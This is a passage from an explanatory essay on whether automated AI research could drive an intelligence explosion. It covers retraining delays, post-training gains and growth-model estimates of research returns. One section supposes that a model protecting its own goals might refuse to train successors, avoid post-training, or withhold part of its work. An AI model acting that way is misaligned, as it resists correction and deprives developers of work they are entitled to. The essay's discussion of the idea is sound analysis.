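| New chips | The hardware | Design, manufacture and installation, then adapting the code | Years |

New chips take longest to arrive, but they don't require a new model. They can run the existing weights once engineers have adapted the code.

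### Changes that leave the training alone

Kernels are the small programs that do a model's calculations on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if kernels use 50% of a chip's capacity, better ones can at most double their efficiency. Rounding the weights has a limit too. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1 would cut the data a chip has to read at most fourfold, and would probably reduce quality a lot.

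Improving an algorithm can also stop helping much if the algorithm does only part of the job, even when it still has plenty of room for improvement. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original. Making it a million times as efficient still leaves just over 50%, so overall efficiency never quite doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it stalls unless AI starts improving the other process too.

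They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as improving the code that runs a model, and less with designing new architectures (ways of arranging a model's layers and calculations). If so, AI may at first be best at making some of the improvements that run out soonest.

Developers can also change what surrounds the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving finished models. It measures each by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the unimproved model would have needed to get the same score. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than nine on many tests. This needed no training, but each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce.

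Most of the techniques gave a gain equivalent to more than five times the training compute. Many of them helped with only one kind of task, so the models didn't necessarily become as good overall as models trained with that much compute.

### Post-training and distillation

Post-training starts from existing weights, so it can be much cheaper than pretraining. In that review, it typically cost less than 1% as much. One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Afterwards, Toolformer beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute.

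More recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match its reasoning counterpart, o1, on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

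Epoch AI's similar comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested that about half the gain came from training and half from longer thinking, which makes each task slower and more expensive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Even without extended thinking, it wrote two to three times as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so longer answers may also explain some of the half credited to training.

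Developers track pretraining by its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve science problems. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

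Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), tried to separate the two contributions in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's capability from its release date and how well its base model (the version that comes out of pretraining) predicted text. Among models with equally good base models, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models. So about 52% of the usual progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) would have happened without better pretraining.

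That is a large share, but it may not hold at the leading laboratories. Some developers also train their models on the output of stronger ones, so a model can improve during post-training because another developer did better pretraining.

Nobody knows how far post-training could go if pretraining stopped improving. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes most methods other than pretraining as "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and argues that post-training cannot bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining.

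The experiments support a weaker limit. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems to control what the models learned at each stage. Post-training improved their reasoning only if pretraining had taught them the basic steps. A model might still combine those steps in ways it never saw in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models of ten sizes on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with stronger pretraining stayed ahead after fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

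Distillation uses one model's output to train another, usually a smaller one. Davidson and colleagues' review describes a small model that learned from a larger model's detailed explanations. The gain was about tenfold, and the training used about 2.5% of the original compute. A laboratory could use distillation to replace a slow, expensive AI researcher with a faster one and run more copies of it. If no suitable small model exists, though, the laboratory has to pretrain one first.

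The compute used for post-training can grow quickly. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, four months after releasing o1. At that pace, it would grow a thousandfold in a year and soon exceed the compute used for pretraining. Post-training would then take as long as pretraining unless the developer found more chips or better methods.

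### What needs a new pretraining run

OpenAI's records suggest that a company can improve its models a lot with little progress in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

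In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration may have a cause other than AI improving AI. In this account, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. When it trained a new base model, two years of discoveries took effect together. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but improvements that need a new training run do have to wait for one, so steady discoveries can show up as a sudden jump.

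Pretraining can also improve much more than kernels can. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by the AI start-up Magic, reports a base model that predicts text as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model but took about 50 times less compute to pretrain.

Using better training data often requires a new training run as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of methods and data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model uses, so the split may differ at full scale.

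### How much retraining slows the loop

A three-month training run looks like a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion that is supposed to take less than a year. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson used two calculations to estimate how much this delay matters, assuming that fully automated research would accelerate without it.

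The first calculation assumes that the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. This number is very uncertain and could be as low as two or higher than ten. If each new generation of AI also needs retraining, the developer has to halve the training time too for the whole cycle to be twice as fast. This takes one more doubling of training efficiency, which the developer uses to train an equally capable model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five.

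With retraining, progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the first doubling takes a month and the rest speed up smoothly, the infinite series of doublings takes 7.7 months without retraining and 9.2 months with it. The delay is proportionally larger in a faster explosion. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, two would be needed with it, and the total would grow from 2 months to 3.4.

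The second calculation is a spreadsheet model that starts when AI has just taken over all AI research. At that point, algorithms are doubling in efficiency every month, about ten times as fast as in 2025. In the version with retraining, half of the compute goes into finding better algorithms and half into training the AI further. A better algorithm makes each new day of training more effective but doesn't improve the training already done, so an AI that has already trained for 100 days gains little at first.

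The table gives the number of months until the model's software efficiency becomes infinite. In reality some limit would stop it sooner.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take about twice as long if the first training run takes 30 days, and about three times as long if it takes 100. The theoretical calculation gives a smaller delay because it assumes developers have already been shortening their runs as software progress gradually sped up, whereas in the spreadsheet automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still at their original length.

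Davidson's retraining columns leave out better serving code and post-training, which would shorten the delay because they can improve the AI while a longer training run is under way. If these account for about half of progress, as Ivanov's estimate suggests, the real time should fall between the column without retraining and the two with it.

Other assumptions may make the estimated delay too short. The spreadsheet assumes the developer can keep training the existing AI, but a very different architecture would usually have to start from random weights. The theoretical version assumes that halving the compute halves the training time, which is false if the remaining work has too many steps that must happen in order.

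### Shorter runs or bigger ones

Developers have so far tended to make training runs longer. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. A company might use an efficiency gain to improve its model instead of finishing sooner. Magic, for example, matched DeepSeek's base model for about $0.5 million, then scaled its training up tenfold to get a better model.

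Newer models don't always use more training compute. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The analysis predicted that GPT-6 would reverse this. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training. 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take 29 days to do that many. So a 30-day run could already produce a strong model, although Anthropic's largest models may have needed more compute.

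Developers' past behaviour may also be a poor guide to what they would do if progress became much faster. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are a mistake, because a developer that started later could use better methods and chips and finish with a better model.

A short calculation shows how this limit depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L gives an amount of effective training proportional to

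L × e^(−gL).

A longer training run has more time to compute, but to finish by the same date it must start earlier, with older chips and algorithms. The best tradeoff is a run of length L = 1/g, where g is the combined exponential growth rate of chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and chips 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4 per year, so the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own result.

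In Davidson's spreadsheet, algorithms double in efficiency every month, which raises g to about 8.6 and cuts the longest worthwhile run to six weeks. Progress that fast would give developers a strong reason to shorten their runs, even if they had been lengthening them for years. The 100-day column is therefore more plausible for a sudden start than for a gradual one.

### A limit on speed

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar conclusion from a more general model. It defines a number R that compares how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above one, the effects of a small extra improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The delay before an improvement helps with further research doesn't affect whether this happens. It does limit how fast the effects can grow, to a rate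 of

ln(R) / delay.

At that maximum, the effects multiply by R once per delay. If R is 1.5, they grow at most 2.25-fold in a year with a half-year delay, and at most about 130-fold with a one-month delay. Adding researchers or chips brings the loop closer to this limit, but raises the limit only if it increases R or shortens the delay.

The model's examples assume a half-year delay, which is reasonable for pretraining. gw says the largest training runs usually take three to four months, and guesses that five to six months separated two of OpenAI's base models in 2026.

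A fixed delay would also rule out the infinite speed in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, because doublings that keep getting shorter need training runs that keep getting shorter too. If every improvement took three months to reach the researchers, the work done in any three-month period would depend only on improvements made before it began. Progress could still accelerate from one period to the next, but it could not become infinite within a single period.

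### Is a successor the same thinker?

The engineers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment remain the same people when their chips get faster. Similarly, better serving code speeds up an AI without replacing the model. A new pretraining run usually starts from random weights, so the resulting model is more like a child with a better brain and better teachers than an adult who has improved.

A successor model can use its predecessor's code and notes, and distillation can teach it to reproduce many of its predecessor's answers. But having a successor doesn't make the old model any better at research.

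Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim that a machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving" could mean that each model gets better or that the system doing the research gets better. The first reading is false for many of the largest software gains. The second can be true even if no model ever improves itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses the second reading and counts human researchers, testing and training as parts of the system. The growth equations don't require the first reading either, because they depend on how much research gets done, not on who does it.

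An intelligence explosion can therefore happen without the same AI persisting throughout, but this makes AI less different from humanity than the usual reply to sceptics suggests. When an improvement needs a new model, AI progresses by each model helping to build its successor, much as humans could progress through repeated genetic enhancement. The AI generations would be much shorter, and models are easy to copy.

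A model that cares what happens to it or to its goals might not want to train a successor, whose goals could differ from its own. It might also avoid post-training, because changing the weights can change what a model tries to do. It would still have a reason to write faster kernels or design better chips, since these leave its weights unchanged. If models worked only on improvements that kept their goals safe, they would miss many of the largest potential gains.

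AI models could also weaken the self-improvement loop by holding back part of their work. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, R is proportional to the share of each gain that reaches the successor. If R were 1.6 with everything passed on, withholding half would reduce it to 0.8, and the effects of each improvement would fade instead of growing.

This would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion. Human researchers could do the work the model withheld, or a developer could assign it to a model with no such preference. A model might also agree to build its replacement once it knew how to pass on its own goals, but its developers would have to solve much the same problem to give the model their goals.

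## Growth models in which researchers can be built

Whether a closed loop accelerates depends on how fast research effort grows compared with how fast progress gets harder. Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it improves each year, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The duplication parameter λ again measures how much extra researchers add to the rate of progress. The idea difficulty β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

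Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and a growing number makes that rate rise. Paul Romer's 1990 model works this way. But *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) points out that technology in the richest economies has improved at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, while the number of researchers has grown greatly. A β above 0 explains this, because the extra researchers only make up for the growing difficulty of improving technology.

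*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in individual industries. Keeping Moore's Law going took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI research has also used up some easy gains that can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

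### The same equation with people and with AI

Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.8 and the first doubling of technology takes a year. In a laboratory with a fixed human staff, R stays the same when A rises. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.8), or 0.57, so the next doubling takes 1.74 times as long.

Now suppose automated researchers do all the work on a fixed stock of chips, and A is the efficiency of the software that runs them. When A doubles, the chips can run twice as many researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.2, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. Ideas get harder to find as quickly as before, but the number of researchers grows fast enough to more than offset this.

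With β at 1.25, the loop is still closed but progress slows. Each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, because the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

| Researchers | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 0.8 | 1.74 | 344 years |
| Automated, on fixed chips | 0.8 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| Fixed human staff | 1.25 | 2.38 | 4,200 years |
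| Automated, on fixed chips | 1.25 | 1.19 | 25 years |

Ten doublings make the technology about a thousand times better. Automated researchers reach that level far sooner than a fixed human staff in both cases, even when their progress slows throughout.

Real research staffs grow. If R grows at a steady percentage rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, a laboratory that adds 10% more people each year can sustain technology growth of 12.5% a year. But the extra people have to come from outside the loop, so their number limits how fast technology can grow.

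The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is roughly the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If automated researchers running on fixed chips do all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, stays exponential when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed for each doubling keeps growing by half, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight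 months.

Software can still improve a lot in a fizzle. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### When people were part of a closed loop

The link between population and ideas described earlier was a similar loop involving humans. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer assumed that for most of history better technology increased the population rather than making people richer. When farmers learned to grow more food, more children survived, and the population grew until each person was again near subsistence. Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of coming up with a new idea, however many other people there are, and that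 everyone can use the idea.

In a simple version of this model, population is proportional to technology, so R grows in proportion to A, as it does for automated researchers. Kremer's basic assumption about ideas corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. With these values, each doubling of technology takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment.

The historical record fits this surprisingly well. Besides the long acceleration, Kremer found support in places that lost contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia. By 1500, the larger landmasses generally had more advanced technology and denser populations. The cases are few and the places differed in many other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect if more people produce more ideas.

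The loop broke when incomes rose well above subsistence and parents began to have smaller families, partly because more of their children survived and educating them cost more. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, although technology has kept improving. Since then, research effort has grown partly because a larger share of people have become researchers, and that share can't rise forever.

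The human loop broke because extra output stopped leading to extra people, not because people ran out of ideas. AI doesn't have this problem, since a richer economy can build more chips and run more automated researchers on them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop in its model alongside the purely technological one.

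The steady growth that sceptics cite happened mostly after the human loop broke, so it is weak evidence about a loop in which better technology does increase the number of researchers.

### Adding chips and the wider economy

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of only about one third. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if machines took over research but people were still essential for producing everything else, technology would eventually grow at half the rate of the population instead of a third. If the population grew by 1% a year, technological growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year but would not explode.

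The estimate may be too low, because as more people became researchers, their average ability probably fell. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Ekerdt and Wu that adjusts for this and finds an r of about 0.6. A developer can avoid this decline by running more copies of its best model. With an r of 0.6, automating research would raise technological growth from 0.6% to 1.5% in the same example.

Even an economy that couldn't sustain a growth explosion might grow much faster for a while. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about as many researchers as there are in the world, and this capacity had been doubling roughly every ten months. If researchers used that period of faster growth to invent machines that could do all other work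 too, the higher growth could last.

The returns to research vary greatly between fields. If λ is 1, the estimates for idea difficulty are about 0.2 for chips, 1 for software and 3.1 for the whole economy, which correspond to r values of 5, 1 and 0.32. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model how research in one sector helps the others. Better chips let a developer run more software researchers, better software lets the same chips run more chip designers, and higher output pays for more of both. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

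A simplified version with only chips and software shows how the loops add up. The number of automated researchers depends on the efficiency of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so percentage gains in the two add together. In the long run, 1% more research effort improves chips by 5% and software by 1%, which allows about 6% more researchers. If AI does only part of the research in a sector, we can multiply that sector's r by AI's share of the work. Growth then accelerates if

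(AI's share of chip research × 5) + (AI's share of software research × 1) > 1.

With these numbers, automating a little over 20% of chip research would be enough by itself to cross the threshold. Automating all software research would only just reach it. If AI automated the same share of both, that share would have to exceed about 17%.

In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The simple formula also gives an explosion, since 1 + 0.05 × 5 is 1.25. They find that growth can still explode while AI can't yet do some tasks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

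These low thresholds depend mainly on the estimate for chips. Trammell and Korinek warn that r is 5 only if the chip industry gained nothing from research in other industries. If half the gains came from outside research, r is 2.5 and the threshold for chip research alone doubles to 40%. The simplified formula also leaves out the years it takes to manufacture new chips, so an explosion driven by hardware could start slowly.

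Weak incentives to invest could also limit growth. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which companies invest in research because they can profit from an invention until a better one replaces it. If progress became too fast, each invention would earn too little to be worth developing, so lower investment would limit growth even if a faster pace were technically possible. This seems less of a problem for an AI developer that mostly wants improvements for its own use.

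### Estimates of r for software

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a technology improves with how fast the effort behind it grows. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews several ways to do this and includes Stockfish, a free chess program improved by volunteers, as one case. It measures Stockfish's progress by how much less computing the program needs to play equally well. Its efficiency rose gradually between 2013 and 2024, apart from a jump in 2020 when developers added a neural network.

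Eth and Davidson collect the central estimates that Epoch AI's researchers obtained for chess and other kinds of software:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, but even there the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for better capabilities and post-training, they guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments.

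Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held back fully automated research, AI progress would reach ten times its 2026 pace within about a year and a half.

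Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, total effort grew almost 3.2-fold a year. Over roughly the same period, training efficiency for language models grew threefold a year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

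A fixed stock of chips would lower all these estimates. If staff account for only a third of research effort, adding automated researchers without adding computing for experiments has only a third of the effect, which brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. This correction assumes a particular trade-off between thinking and experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that trade-off in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

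### How one forecast arrives at 1.2

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
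| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains on ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment is to measure software by how much research it can do, so a more capable model can count as several copies of the old one. They estimate that using a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a better model is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity both suggest that better capabilities are worth more than extra copies, but neither shows how much more for AI research. The adjustment greatly affects the final estimate, which would be 0.6 without it.

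The correction for computing is just as important. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, while Ho and Whitfill would cut it by two thirds, which would bring the final estimate down to about 0.5. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important experiments need about as much computing as training a leading model. Such experiments need more computing as models grow, so past growth in computing didn't let researchers run more of them. If that is right, researchers have already been making progress without a growing number of large experiments.

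They also made a separate estimate that leaves out improvements in capabilities and counts only reductions in the cost of running a model at an existing level of skill. This is closer to the loop in Jones's equation, where a more efficient model means more copies. Allowing for the possibility that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts running costs only two- to fourfold, they get an r between 1 and 2. They make deductions for fixed hardware and approaching limits only after this step, so the range is less favourable to an explosion than it looks.

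Davidson and Houlden treat 1.2 as the middle of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. The evidence supports a range at least that wide and doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

### A simulated explosion

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after AI takes over all research at a company. They replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, so total thinking rises 900-fold. With the number of chips fixed, they assume this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. Because they think AI software had been doubling about every three months, the median first doubling takes 11 days.

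From then on, each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. The parameter p is the effect of extra thinking on the speed of progress, after allowing for both duplicated work and the need for computing. Its median value is 0.3, so with r at 1.2 each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before.

The simulation also includes a limit on how much any algorithm can get out of the same computing. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily as software approaches this limit, where it reaches zero. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after software has gone through a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and the limit, and progress then starts to slow down. In this median case, most of the speedup comes from the eightfold jump at the start, and the loop adds fairly little.

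One estimate puts the limit on efficiency gains between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. This range is based on a comparison of AI training with human learning. It assumes that training such an AI takes 10^28 operations and that a person's brain performs about 10^24 while the person grows up and learns a profession. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need 10,000 times less computing, though the estimate allows for anything from 100 to 1 million times less.

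Human learning could be more efficient too. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, if we count one per second. A common rule for language models is to use about 20 tokens of training data per weight. If the same rule applied to brains, an equally capable system with far fewer connections and far more data could need 10,000 to 100,000 times less computing. Better teaching material and learning algorithms could add further gains. Davidson and Houlden admit that much of this is guesswork, and it is unclear whether a rule for language models applies to the brain at all.

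They ran the simulation many times with different values drawn from their ranges:

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress in the simulation includes the usual gains from adding computing. The simulation assumes that software provides half of each year's progress, so three years' worth takes six years' worth of software improvements. In a separate version, time spent training new models hardly changes the results. In another, automation arrives gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. That version also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement, because it begins before AI has used up the easier gains.

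Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, and possibly more than ten times as fast, but not thirty times without a radically new approach to AI. They have little confidence in the exact numbers. The upper bound depends on their guess about how far software can improve, and the simulation depends on research being fully automated. Adding chips during the explosion would make progress faster than in the simulation.

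### What past data cannot show about automated research

Even deciding whose work to count is hard. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up, because the price depended on work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. AI has the same problem. Ho and Whitfill note that language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to research on image recognition. If research effort in other fields and at universities grew more slowly than at AI companies, including it would raise the estimates of r.

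Erdil and colleagues found that in many fields, an equation that includes research effort fits the data no better than one that leaves it out. Research may still have an effect, but effort and technology both tend to grow smoothly, so it is hard to tell from a few decades of data how much one depends on the other.

We can also infer only the ratio of λ to β from past growth rates, not the size of either. An r of 1.25 could come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.8, as in the first example, and fully automated research would then double its pace after five doublings of technology. But it could also come from a λ of 0.1 and a β of 0.08, and the pace would then double only after 50 doublings, by which point software might have reached its limits.

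AI researchers may have a different λ and β from human ones. Like Solomonoff, Trammell and Korinek think that building larger AI systems, and not just more of them, could weaken diminishing returns. An AI might be able to combine more ideas at once than a person can, which could make new ideas easier to find. But research may need information that comes only from using technology in the real world. In that case, even millions of excellent AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply it.

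Economists have mostly tested Jones's equation on research workforces that grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold in a few years, and nobody knows whether the equation would still hold at that pace. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power to see how much progress each makes. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though few organizations have enough chips to do this at full scale.

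## Better researchers versus more researchers

Jones's equation describes a research workforce with a single number, R, which implies that a laboratory can always make up for weak researchers by adding more of them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI tests this idea using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If R is all that matters, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

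Yudkowsky raised the same objection by noting that a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a person does in one. *Sustained Strong Recursion* adds that a chimpanzee can't do in 100 years what a human does in 95, although the two share 95% of their genetic material. Yudkowsky concluded that better-designed minds, larger minds, faster minds and more numerous minds all scale differently.

The students are a less extreme case, because they could do a good part of a research team's work. A thousand of them would write test code and check data much faster than Radford could alone. But they would get stuck on tasks none of them can do. Tadepalli therefore replaces the single number with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

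### Why both have to improve

In the model, people can do every research task and AI can do a share α of them. The number of people and the stock of chips stay fixed. The tasks depend on one another, so extra work on one can't fully make up for neglect of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much work on one task can substitute for work on another. When σ is near zero, the most neglected task limits the speed of research as a whole.

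Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers, and its chips can run X automated ones, each as productive as a person on the tasks it can do. If σ is 0.5, which keeps the formula simple, the amount of research they do together is

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/100).

With no AI, R is 100. The formula applies when each automated task gets more effort than each human-only task. Otherwise, people also help with the automated tasks, and R is 100 + X.

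| Share of tasks AI can do | Automated researchers | Research done |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 960 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 2,160 |
| 80% | Unlimited | 2,500 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 95% | 10,000 | 8,700 |

In the first row, the 100 people can concentrate on the fifth of the tasks that AI can't do. If AI then becomes ten times as efficient, the laboratory does a little over twice as much research. Further gains help less and less, because the same 100 people still have to do the remaining fifth, and R can't rise above 2,500.

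Improving capability alone helps even less in this example. If AI learns to do 95% of the tasks, the same 1,000 automated researchers have to cover more of them, and R rises by only 14%. There are 1,100 researchers in total, so R can't exceed 1,100 even if AI learns to do everything. When capability and efficiency both improve, the laboratory does nine times as much research as in the first row.

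For progress to keep accelerating, both improvements also have to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Suppose each 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. With λ and β from Jones's equation, an explosion requires

efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

and

capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

The first condition is essentially the earlier requirement that r exceed 1, applied to the cost of running AI. The second arises because tasks only humans can do put a ceiling on research. If efficiency were unlimited, R would equal the number of people divided by (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), and this ceiling must also rise fast enough. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

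### From task lengths to automated work

Inference efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year by Tadepalli's pooled estimate, and the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The efficiency return is the ratio of these growth rates in natural logarithms, 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

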